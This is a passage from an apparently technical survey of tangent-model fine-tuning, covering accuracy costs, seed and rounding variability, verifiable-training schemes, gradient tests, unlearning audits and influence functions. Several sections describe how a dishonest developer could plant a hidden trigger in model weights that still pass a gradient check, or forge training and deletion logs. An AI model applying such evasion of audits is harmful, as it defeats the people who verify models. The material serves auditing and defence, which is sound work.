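Even this comparison may understate how far the tangent model trails ordinary fine-tuning on distant tasks. In Achille and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily fine-tuned ResNet-50, a much smaller and older network, reached 90.4% accuracy on Cars and 85.5% on Aircrafts, while the ordinarily fine-tuned transformer reached 75.6% and 77.7%. The setups differ, since the ResNet runs trained the whole network and could use random crops, but 75.6% seems unlikely to be the best a large transformer can do on Cars. If about 90% is attainable, the tangent transformer's 71.3% is nearly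 20 points below what ordinary fine-tuning can achieve, rather than about 4.

The LQF baselines have a milder version of the same problem. On Stanford Dogs, training only the last layer gave an error of 9.9%, against 13.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The dataset's images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained features already suit it and further training can easily do harm. Achille and colleagues searched two learning rates for the main comparison, although they found that the best effective rate for ordinary fine-tuning varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Nearly the same rate worked for LQF on every task, so a developer with little time for tuning may lose less accuracy by switching to a tangent model than a comparison with a well-tuned network would suggest.

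For tasks close to pretraining, training the classification layer alone is a simpler convex option and nearly as accurate. On the five datasets near ImageNet, the better tangent transformer beat it by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The tangent model had a larger advantage on Cars, where it reached 71.3% against 57.4%, and with ResNet-50 on Oxford Flowers, where it roughly halved the error.

Resetting the transformer's last attention block to random weights before linearizing gave the best one-block tangent model on six of the seven datasets. This raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, perhaps because the last block's features are too specific to the pretraining task. But a developer who does this has to declare the random weights as part of the tangent point. The seven-block models did not need the reset.

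Liu and colleagues also used a rescaled squared loss, which gives the correct class a larger target and can weight its error differently from errors on the other classes. It beat plain squared loss by 9.0 points on average and cross-entropy by 1.5. The loss is still quadratic in the weight change, so the closed-form solution and the exact removal formula still hold once they include the class weights.

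The choice of pretrained network can matter more than linearization. On MIT-67, a tangent ViT-L pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images reached 75.4% accuracy. Pretraining on classification gave 89.3%, and adding a first stage of pretraining on captioned images gave 91.8%. The pretraining datasets also differed in size, so the objective is not the only cause. A better network doesn't help on every dataset. On Aircrafts, the tangent transformer's best result was 62.2%, below the 65.5% of Achille and colleagues' tangent ResNet-50.

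### CLIP and T5

More recent studies use tangent models to combine several fine-tuned models into one. Adding two weight changes in a tangent model adds their output corrections exactly, whereas in an ordinary network the sum can land in a region of weight space that neither training run visited. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard showed in 2023 that linearized fine-tuning reduces interference between the combined tasks, according to *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026).

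When the aim is one model for several tasks, a tangent model can be more accurate than an ordinary network. Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, separately on eight datasets that include cars, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. For each version, they added up the eight weight changes. With the smallest of three CLIP models, the combined tangent model averaged 76.7% accuracy and the combined ordinary network 32.0%. Scaling down the sum by a factor chosen on validation data raised the ordinary network to 73.5%, compared with 78.8% for the tangent model. With the largest CLIP model, the scaled versions reached 84.5% for the ordinary network and 88.0% for the tangent model.

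The cost on a single task is harder to read off, because Porrello and colleagues list single-task averages only for ordinary fine-tuning. However, they also report each combined model's normalized accuracy, which appears to be its accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with one model per task. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough estimate of the tangent model's single-task accuracy:

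| Pretrained model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tangent model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.9 | 88 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.4 | 90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93.8 | 93 |
| T5-base (six language tasks) | 85.9 | 83 |

The estimated loss in accuracy is about three points for the smallest CLIP model, shrinking to about one for the largest, and about three for T5-base, a language model tested here on judging how pairs of sentences relate. These estimates could easily be off by half a point, since an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. As with the older results, a small average loss can hide a large loss on one dataset.

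### The cost of running a tangent model

The tangent model still needs more compute after training. A developer can add a LoRA update to the original weight matrices and then run the network as before. Adding u to the weights of a tangent model would turn it back into an ordinary network, with different outputs and none of the guarantees, so every query requires computing both the original output and the correction.

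Liu and colleagues expect inference to need at most about twice as much computation as the original network. In their own measurement, it took about three times as long, at 0.065 seconds per image compared with 0.021 for the original. Training took 0.204 seconds per image, compared with 0.147. They processed one image at a time, and larger batches would be faster. Layers below the first linearized one run as usual, so linearizing only the last block should add little computation.

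Memory needs rise too. Porrello and colleagues measured a peak of 11.5 gigabytes when training a tangent model, against 8.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Is ordinary fine-tuning already linear?

Linearizing a network would lose almost no accuracy if the network already behaved like a tangent model under ordinary fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) examines whether RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, behaves this way on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In each task, the model fills in a blank in a sentence. To classify a film review, for instance, it compares "great" and "terrible" as the missing word in a short sentence after the review.

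They first fitted a kernel model to the gradient features, which is a convex problem of the same kind as training a tangent model. With 64 examples per class and kernels matched to plain gradient descent, the results included:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Kernel model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
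| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (the same question, other data) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel model scored about 4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on average across all 14 tasks, with both 16 and 64 examples per class. LQF's advantage with few examples therefore does not carry over to this language model.

Malladi and colleagues attribute the large gaps to the wording of the prompts. If the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, the network needs only a small adjustment, and they prove that such fine-tuning becomes linear in the limit of very wide networks. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task. In a direct comparison on six tasks, replacing the prompt with a new classification layer left the kernel model up to 16 points behind on tasks where the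 gap with a prompt was only 3. A developer who wants a tangent language model should therefore build it on the outputs for existing words where possible, which also avoids a randomly initialized output layer.

They then tested whether ordinary fine-tuning stays linear. For each run, they inserted the weight change from fine-tuning into the first-order expansion and measured how much of the improvement over the pretrained model the expansion reproduced. They also checked whether the kernel stayed roughly constant during training and whether the kernel model came within 10% of fine-tuning's performance. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed these tests.

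A run counted as linear even if the expansion recovered only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so up to half of that improvement could depend on non-linear effects. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The kernel model solved AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly on it. Malladi and colleagues suspect that a very small learning rate would have kept fine-tuning linear, but their search picked a larger one because it performed best. If so, tuning the learning rate for accuracy can push a network away from its tangent model even on a task the tangent model can solve.

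One of their theorems supports the linearized form of LoRA that trains only one of the two factors. If the rank is large enough, the kernel of this smaller model is, with high probability, close to that of the full tangent model on the training examples. The two models should then have similar accuracy, though the theorem does not guarantee that the usual rank of 8 is large enough.

### Why nearly linear is not enough

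The distance penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added to ordinary fine-tuning made it only somewhat more linear. In their tests on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, penalties up to a strength of 10 barely reduced accuracy. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy was 79.7% without a penalty and 79.6% at a strength of 10. On SST-2, it was 91.6% without a penalty and 91.2% at a strength of 10, although weaker penalties did better than either. At a strength of 50, accuracy on CoLA dropped to 74.6%.

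The penalty shortened the weight change much more than it reduced the non-linearity, and the networks still differed clearly from their linearized counterparts. On SST-2, a penalty strength of 10 cut the length of the weight change from 2.52 to 0.34, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predicted probabilities and those of its linearized counterpart fell only from 0.54 to 0.43. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. If it is in the usual natural-logarithm units, 0.43 is about the divergence between a prediction that is 93% confident and one that is split evenly between two answers. On CoLA, the divergence fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

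Even a much smaller divergence would not bring the guarantees with it, because they depend on the curvature of the loss. For squared loss with a ridge penalty, the Hessian of an ordinary network is

Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + λI − Σᵢ eᵢ∇²fᵢ,

where ∇fᵢ and ∇²fᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the output on example i at the current weights, and eᵢ is the remaining error. Porrello and colleagues give the same decomposition in a more general form. In a tangent model, the last term is zero. In an ordinary network, it can make the curvature negative in some directions, and then the loss is not convex.

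A network's outputs can be close to its tangent model's even when its loss has many more local minima. A contrived example is a network with one weight, u, and output f(u) = u + 0.01(1 − cos 100u). Its tangent model at u = 0 is u, and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.02. With one training example, a target output of 2 and λ = 1, the tangent model's loss has a single minimum at u = 1. The network's loss has 21 local minima, spread from about u = 0.045 to u = 1.28. At the first of these, the gradient is zero but the loss is almost twice its lowest value, so a reviewer who applied the gradient test there would wrongly conclude that the weight was optimal.

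Real networks may not behave this badly. If a developer could prove that the last term never outweighs λ within some region around the pretrained weights, the loss would be strongly convex there, and weaker local versions of the guarantees would apply. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not prove this. Their bound on output drift assumes limits on how fast the outputs and their gradients change with the weights. When they estimate such a limit for a real model, they measure how fast the outputs change with the input rather than with the weights.

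Their training rule creates a further problem for an auditor. It applies the penalty only when the gradient from the data also pulls the weights back toward the pretrained ones. At any minimum of the penalized loss other than the pretrained weights, the data gradient and the penalty must pull equally hard in opposite directions. The rule switches the penalty off there, so the weights keep moving. A model trained this way cannot settle at such a minimum. Since the penalized loss is the one its developer would naturally declare, the gradient test should fail even if the developer reports the training honestly.

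### Generative models

All of these accuracy figures come from classification. T5-base produces its answers as text, but its tasks have only two or three possible answers. The theory of Malladi and colleagues also covers models that generate text from left to right, but they experimented only with RoBERTa, which fills in blanks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned two small text generators, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, to classify sentences and reviews. They reported accuracy and the condition number of the kernel for these models, but did not compare the fine-tuned models with their linearized counterparts.

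Classification scores are a poor guide to how much accuracy convex fine-tuning would lose in text generation. A generative model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, whereas Malladi and colleagues compared a handful of label words. Each generated token also becomes part of the input for later ones, so a small loss of accuracy per token can build up over a long answer. The squared losses that helped the image models so much are also less convenient for text generation, since the kernel grows with the number of outputs.

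## Repeated runs and third-party checks

A convex objective sacrifices some accuracy but should give a result that doesn't depend on the seed. How useful this is depends on how much the seed affects results in ordinary fine-tuning, and on whether real training runs get close enough to the minimum to benefit.

### Variation in average scores

Most of the early evidence comes from BERT. On small datasets, Dodge and colleagues found large differences in average accuracy between seeds. On a large dataset, average accuracy can be stable while accuracy on a particular skill varies. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reports 100 runs of fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the data order and the starting values of the new layer. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs in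 which the subject and object swap places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Results can also vary between runs in much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. When the benchmark score did not improve, they spent several weeks building five more training corpora. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. By their calculation, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. All three models still reasoned almost entirely in Greek.

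Other recent studies found less variation. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three LoRA runs scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares three ways of teaching models new facts, with three runs per setting, and reports standard deviations from 0.35 to 5.29 points across methods and settings. In one setting, fine-tuning lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 4.56 points in two of the runs and by 0.35 in the third.

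Part of the variation between seeds comes from poor settings. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained classifiers with 400 million weights to recognize unsafe prompts, using up to 15 seeds for each design. Standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 points. One LoRA design had a standard deviation of 2.0 points with a conventional learning rate. Cutting that rate to a quarter reduced the standard deviation to 0.65 points and raised average accuracy by 1.9 points. A developer worried about variation between seeds should therefore tune the learning rate before giving up accuracy for a convex objective.

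Data order matters partly because of the optimizer. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, steps along a running average of recent gradients, so an early gradient influences more steps than a late one. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that over a window of 16 steps the first gradient gets a weight of 0.815 and the last gets 0.100. Within such a window, halving a small learning rate cuts the effect of swapping two groups of examples to a quarter under plain gradient descent, but only to a half under AdamW.

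Sweeney then fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on two mixtures of math and code, using 25 random data orders for each. The mixtures gave almost the same loss. A comparison based on a single order ranked them wrongly 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at the highest. Fixing the order would make such a comparison repeatable but no more reliable. The derivation doesn't require a non-convex loss, so it also applies to a tangent model that stops training before it converges.

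### Variation in individual answers

Two models with the same score can still give different answers in particular cases. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was one of the most stable tasks in the RoBERTa experiments of Zhou and colleagues, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across five seeds. Even so, two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), runs with two different seeds got the same score on a 1,000-item test but gave different answers on 17 items. The same report describes an apparent benefit of more training data that disappeared when the team averaged over three new seeds.

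*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines the problem in medical models and cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. Fine-tuned language models follow this rule only loosely. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the error rate on BoolQ was 15%, three times the disagreement rate. On COPA, the small causal reasoning test, the error rate was 27% and the disagreement rate was 32%. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights probably share many of their errors, which would explain the low disagreement rate on BoolQ.

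The seed can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of one small fine-tuned model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

A unique optimum would end these disagreements, but it would not make the disputed answers better justified. A different λ also gives a different optimum, which will change some borderline answers. The advantage for the developer is that there are few arbitrary choices, and a reviewer can read them in the declaration.

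### Rounding and the order of addition

Even a run with the same seed may not repeat exactly, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the same rounding differences occur in the last digit.

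Training a network involves many long sums. GPUs compute them in pieces, and the way they divide a sum depends on the chip, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Some operations combine the pieces in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same machine can differ. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they compute a × b + c.

Rounding differences usually affect scores less than the seed does. In *LODESTAR* (2026), repeating a reinforcement-learning run with the same seed and data changed the average score from 0.5343 to 0.5333, while different data seeds in the same setup gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. The repeated run also drew new random samples from the model, so rounding may account for only part of the difference. Alderete and colleagues warn that their runs are not exactly repeatable at a fixed seed, although the one fully fine-tuned model they retrained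 as a check matched the original on every test prompt.

Rounding matters more in the low-precision formats that make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-weight language model across four GPUs instead of two. This changed 18 times as many next-token predictions in a 4-bit format as in the common 16-bit format.

Convexity limits the differences that rounding creates between runs, but some of them shrink very slowly. In an ordinary network, a tiny difference between two runs can grow because the loss curves downward in some directions. In a tangent model, each plain gradient step multiplies the difference by one minus the step size times the curvature. Where the curvature is large, the difference soon disappears. Where the only curvature comes from a ridge penalty with λ = 0.00001, a difference takes about 690,000 steps to halve at a step size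 of 0.1. Two developers using different chips would therefore still have small differences in the flattest directions at the end of any realistic run.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical answers either. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measures how the outputs of trained text classifiers change with how a server runs them. When decisions depended on a fixed score threshold, padding short texts differently changed 18.5% of them, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 3.1%. Batch size had almost no effect. A developer who promises reproducible decisions has to declare the serving setup along with the weights, whether or not the model is linear.

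### Do tangent models reach the minimum?

The evidence that published tangent models converged is weak. LQF's condition number of 1,482 made slow convergence likely. Achille and colleagues also got a higher test error without the preconditioner. The preconditioner doesn't move the minimum, so at least one of the two versions must have stopped before reaching it.

The *Supplementary Material for LQF* comes closest to a repeated-runs test, reporting results for a second round of training with the Adam optimizer. The two rounds differ by at most 0.6 points of test error on seven of the ten datasets, and by more on birds (0.9), aircraft (1.4) and cars (3.1). Different values of λ may explain part of these differences, but 3.1 points is more than the standard deviation between seeds in most of the ordinary fine-tuning studies above.

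Achille and colleagues also tested incremental training on MIT-67, a dataset of indoor scenes. They added training images in stages, each time continuing from the previous weights, training on all the images so far, and stopping once the training error had stayed below 0.5% for five passes. An ordinary network trained this way was substantially less accurate in the end than one retrained from scratch at each stage. The incremental LQF model stayed close to the retrained network throughout. In a further comparison, removing any single component of LQF hurt performance slightly, but much less than switching to an ordinary network did.

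This is good evidence that a developer can update a tangent model without the usual loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the final model doesn't depend on the path of training. The retrained network in the comparison was an ordinary one, and ordinary fine-tuning and LQF have almost the same error on MIT-67 anyway (20.5% and 20.7%). A direct test would compare the weights and accuracy of an incremental LQF model with those of an LQF model trained from scratch. The stopping rule is also a problem, because a model can classify nearly all its training images correctly long before its squared loss reaches the minimum. The final weights may therefore still reflect the order in which the images arrived.

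### Where seeds return

Some tangent models depend on the seed even at the exact minimum, because the tangent point contains random numbers. For example, Liu and colleagues reset the last attention block before linearizing their tangent transformers.

Declaring the seed is not enough to fix this because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. Their system avoids the problem by computing each random value directly from the seed and that value's position in the sequence. A developer without such a generator should publish the random weights, which for one attention block make up less than 5% of the network.

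LoRA has the same difficulty, since its tangent model trains only the factor B and keeps A at its random starting values. If two examples give a layer the inputs h and h′, training the full weight matrix gives a kernel that contains the inner product h·h′. Training only B replaces it with (Ah)·(Ah′), the inner product after A has compressed each input to r numbers.

If the entries of A are independent Gaussians with variance 1/r, then ‖Ah‖² equals ‖h‖² on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), which is 50% at rank 8 and 25% at rank 32. Each adapted matrix has its own random A, so much of this noise averages out over the network. If 100 matrices contributed equally at rank 8, about 5% would remain. This may be too little to affect accuracy much, but it is far too much for two developers to get the same weights.

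In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's LoRA runs, the seed set both the data order and the random factor A. Linearizing the model and training it to convergence would remove the effect of data order but not that of A. The random output layers and image crops discussed earlier also make the result depend on the seed. In each case the developer can make the result unique again by publishing the random values, though this lengthens the declaration.

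### Replaying a training run

An auditor can also verify an ordinary network by repeating its training. Most later work builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and data used at each step. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the steps from the weights saved at the start of each, and measures how far the result is from the next saved weights. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely, so the auditor accepts any distance below a threshold.

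The threshold is the weak point because it must allow for normal differences between chips, which also gives a dishonest developer room to cheat. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples are enough to plant a hidden trigger, and that a check with a tolerance could miss them. Researchers have also found ways to forge training records that pass such checks.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the slack by controlling the rounding. The developer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the intermediate results to 32 bits. Two chips then nearly always round to the same number, because their differences lie far below the last digit kept. They may still round differently when a value is very close to a rounding boundary, so the developer records whether it was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds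 the same way. With this method they repeated training runs exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, including fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The method slows the arithmetic and requires a log of rounding decisions.

Newer systems get identical results without that log. Donaghy and colleagues fix the order of every addition on every type of chip. Auditors get the full dataset, the code, and the weights saved every 100 steps. Each auditor can replay a few steps on an ordinary computer while others cover the rest. According to Rhyner and colleagues, this takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal 16-bit training.

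Rhyner and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. Rounding causes disagreement only if a running total needs more digits than the hardware keeps. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that 99.2% of the sums the researchers measured fit exactly into the 24 significant bits of a standard GPU total, whatever order the numbers are added in. Their software identifies the sums that are certain to fit and computes the others with a slower, exact method. Training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Across three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, the method increased the time per step by 12% to 60% for larger inputs and by up to 77% for smaller ones.

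Repeating a run on the same hardware adds even less overhead. The main slowdown is in the backward pass of the attention layers, which computes their gradients. *DASH* (2026) reports that making this step deterministic can lower its throughput by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling speeds up the deterministic version by up to 1.28 times. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a widely used training library, provided the setup is unchanged.

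*Verde* (2025) describes a way to reduce the auditor's work. A client gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that operation. This works as long as at least one provider is honest and all of them use arithmetic that produces bit-for-bit identical results.

Zero-knowledge proofs, like the one Akgül and colleagues propose for fine-tuning, let the auditor check a run without seeing the data or repeating any training. Producing them takes the developer a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove each training step for a network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. The auditor could check the 1.63-megabyte proof in 0.13 seconds, however long the training had been.

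| Check | Cost | Tolerance | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Developer stores weights, auditor repeats some intervals | A distance between weights | Data in order, settings, saved weights |
| Controlled rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 64-bit arithmetic, auditor repeats the run | None | The same, plus the rounding log |
| Fixed order (Donaghy and colleagues) | 5.2 to 6.8 times normal training time | None | Data, code, saved weights |
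| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 12% to 77% more time per step | None | Data, code, settings, a GPU that supports the format |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 15 minutes per step for a small network | None | The proof and commitments to the data and model |
| Gradient test of a tangent model | One pass over the data | A gradient length, divided by λ | Data, tangent point, loss, final weights |

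### Checking the endpoint instead

The gradient test in the last row mainly saves work for the developer, who doesn't have to record weights, seeds or data order during training, or use special arithmetic, and can choose any hardware and optimizer that reaches the minimum. It saves the reviewer less, because it takes as much computation as one pass of training, and fine-tuning often takes only about three passes. A reviewer who replays a run can also check just a few random steps, while the gradient test requires the whole dataset, because the contributions of individual examples are not zero at the minimum and cancel only when added together with the penalty's. In the three-example problem from earlier, a reviewer who left out the third example would measure a gradient of length 0.35 at the exact optimum.

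However, the penalties that Achille and colleagues used make the test a very weak check on the weights. With λ = 0.00001, a gradient of length 0.001 guarantees only that the submitted weights are within 100 of the optimum. For comparison, the entire weight change in one of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' unpenalized RoBERTa runs had a length of 2.5. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would require a gradient shorter than 0.0000001. This is close to the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so both developer and reviewer would probably need 64-bit precision.

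The same gradient gives a much better guarantee about the outputs on the training data. Suppose the squared loss is averaged over the training examples, with the usual factor of ½. In a direction where the data add curvature c, a gradient of length s means the weights are off by s/(c + λ), which changes the training outputs by a root mean square of √c·s/(c + λ). This change is largest when c equals λ, where it is s/(2√λ), or 0.16 with the numbers above. LQF trains the output for the correct class towards a target of 15, so the submitted model would match the optimal one to about 1% on its training data.

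New inputs have no such protection, which a dishonest provider can exploit. Suppose the training set contains one example with gradient features (1, 1) and target 2, and λ is 0.00001. The optimum is almost exactly (1, 1), but a provider submits (51, −49). The output on the training example is still 2, and the objective's gradient has length 0.0007, so the submission passes a test with tolerance 0.001. On an input with gradient features (1, 0), the optimal model adds 1 to the pretrained output, while the submitted model adds 51.

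A real tangent model has millions of weights and usually far fewer training examples, so its weights can change in many directions without affecting its output on any of those examples. A provider could plant a trigger by changing the weights in one of these directions. An exact replay of the training would catch this, because training on the examples alone would not produce such a change.

The developer can close the gap by choosing a larger λ, which tightens the bound but may reduce accuracy. The LQF supplement reports no major differences in accuracy across the values of λ that Achille and colleagues tried, up to 0.001. At that value, a gradient of length 0.001 limits the weight error to 1 instead of 100. Another way is for the provider to submit coefficients instead of the weight change itself. The optimal weight change is always a weighted sum of the training examples' gradient features,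 so the reviewer can build it in one backward pass from the coefficients of that sum, one for each example and output. The provider then can't hide a change in directions outside the span of these features. In the example above, this would exclude (51, −49), because it is not a multiple of (1, 1).

An honest developer can also fail the test. AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the ridge term to the gradient. Because AdamW rescales the gradient of the data loss but not the decay, the weights generally don't settle at the minimum of the ridge objective, however long training runs. Achille and colleagues put the penalty in the loss itself, and a developer who expects a gradient test should do the same.

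No one appears to have published a gradient test of a trained tangent model. Achille and colleagues report test errors and curvature, but not the length of the final gradient. The closest published work is Guo and colleagues' deletion method for linear output layers, which limits how large the gradient can be after data is removed. Until someone measures final gradients on networks of realistic size, it is unclear whether normal training can meet a tolerance strict enough to be useful.

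### Why unlearning needs a procedure

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that a reviewer can't confirm a deletion from the weights alone. Training on two different datasets can give the same weights, so a developer could leave the model untouched and claim that training without the deleted example would have produced the same ones.

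A training log can't prove that a model was trained without a deleted example. If one step used that example, the developer can search the remaining data for another batch with nearly the same gradient and log that batch instead. An auditor who replays the step and allows for small numerical differences will accept it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of algorithms. A developer can prove to an auditor only that they followed a particular procedure designed to be open to inspection.

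Exact replay makes the forgery much harder, because the substitute batch would have to reproduce the gradient to the last bit. A strongly convex objective also answers part of the argument, because once the parties have fixed the tangent point, λ and the remaining data, only one retrained model is possible, and the reviewer can test for it. If the untouched model passes an exact test, honest retraining would have returned the same weights, so the developer has gained nothing by skipping it.

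Even with a tangent model, the final gradient isn't enough to verify a deletion. The deleted example may have been part of the pretraining data behind the tangent point, or it may have influenced the choice of λ. A real test also has a tolerance, and with a small λ the old weights may pass even though the optimum has moved. The developer might also keep using a copy of the data elsewhere. The reviewer therefore still needs records of how the developer made each choice and what happened to the data.

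## Predicting the effect of a training example

With squared loss, the removal formula gives the exact change in a tangent model when the developer leaves out one training example. This requires converged weights and exact curvature, which real models have only approximately. The developer can check a prediction directly by retraining without the example and comparing the outputs.

### Influence functions and the datamodeling score

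Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old tool from robust statistics to machine learning. Give every training example an importance in the loss, 1 if it counts in full and 0 if it is absent. The influence of an example on a query, such as the model's loss on one test input, is the rate at which the query's value changes as the importance moves away from 1. Extending that rate down to 0 predicts the effect of removal. At the minimum of a strictly convex loss, the predicted change is

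q · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

where q is the gradient of the query's value with respect to the weights, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Koh and Liang never invert H. They solve for s = H⁻¹q iteratively, once per query, and then the inner product s·∇ℓᵢ gives the prediction for any training example.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a logistic regression model that recognizes handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

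Later studies usually remove random groups of examples and report a linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researchers draw many random subsets, each perhaps 1% of the training data, then retrain without each subset and record the loss on a query. They also predict each loss from the attribution scores, usually by adding up those of the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across the subsets, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual losses rank the subsets in the same order, and 0 is chance. Since only the order counts, predictions that are ten times too small can still score 1. A high LDS also doesn't show that the prediction for any single example is right.

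### Why influence functions fail in ordinary networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50. Weight decay and the choice of test point also strongly affected the quality of the estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources. A tangent model with a ridge penalty avoids most of them:

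| Source | Ordinary network | Tangent model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula describes retraining from the current weights, but retraining from the original ones may reach a different minimum | Absent, since there is one minimum |
| Damping | A term added to make H invertible holds the predicted weights near the current ones | Absent if the declared penalty is the only such term |
| Unfinished training | Retraining changes the model partly because it trains for longer | Absent at the minimum |
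| Linearization | The formula extends a rate of change all the way to removal | The leverage factor corrects it exactly for squared loss |
| Solver | H⁻¹q is only approximate | Remains |

Warm starts, damping and unfinished training caused most of the mismatch in every network examined. In most of those networks, linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict well what happens when a developer raises the loss on one example while holding the weights, and the outputs on the training data, close to their current values. They call this response the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance between outputs that for squared loss is half the squared difference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for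 language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. The prediction is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, but an auditor can't use it to determine what the developer would have got by training without the example.

Convexity therefore removes the most damaging sources of error, but not solver error. Solver error mattered little in the networks Bae and colleagues studied, though it may matter more in a tangent model with a tiny penalty.

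### What LQF tested

Applied to a new input, the removal formula gives the exact change in the output as

−eᵢ · (g·H⁻¹gᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ),

where g holds the new input's gradient features, and eᵢ and hᵢ are the error and leverage of the removed example. Achille and colleagues can't compute H⁻¹ for a whole network, so they substitute K-FAC, the approximation they already use as a preconditioner. K-FAC handles each layer separately and replaces its part of H with a product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2 million numbers stand in for a trillion.

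An inaccurate preconditioner only slows training, but the same inaccuracy in the removal formula changes the predicted effect of removing an example, especially one with high leverage. If an example's true leverage h is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98, the factor 1/(1 − h) drops from 100 to 50, which halves the predicted effect.

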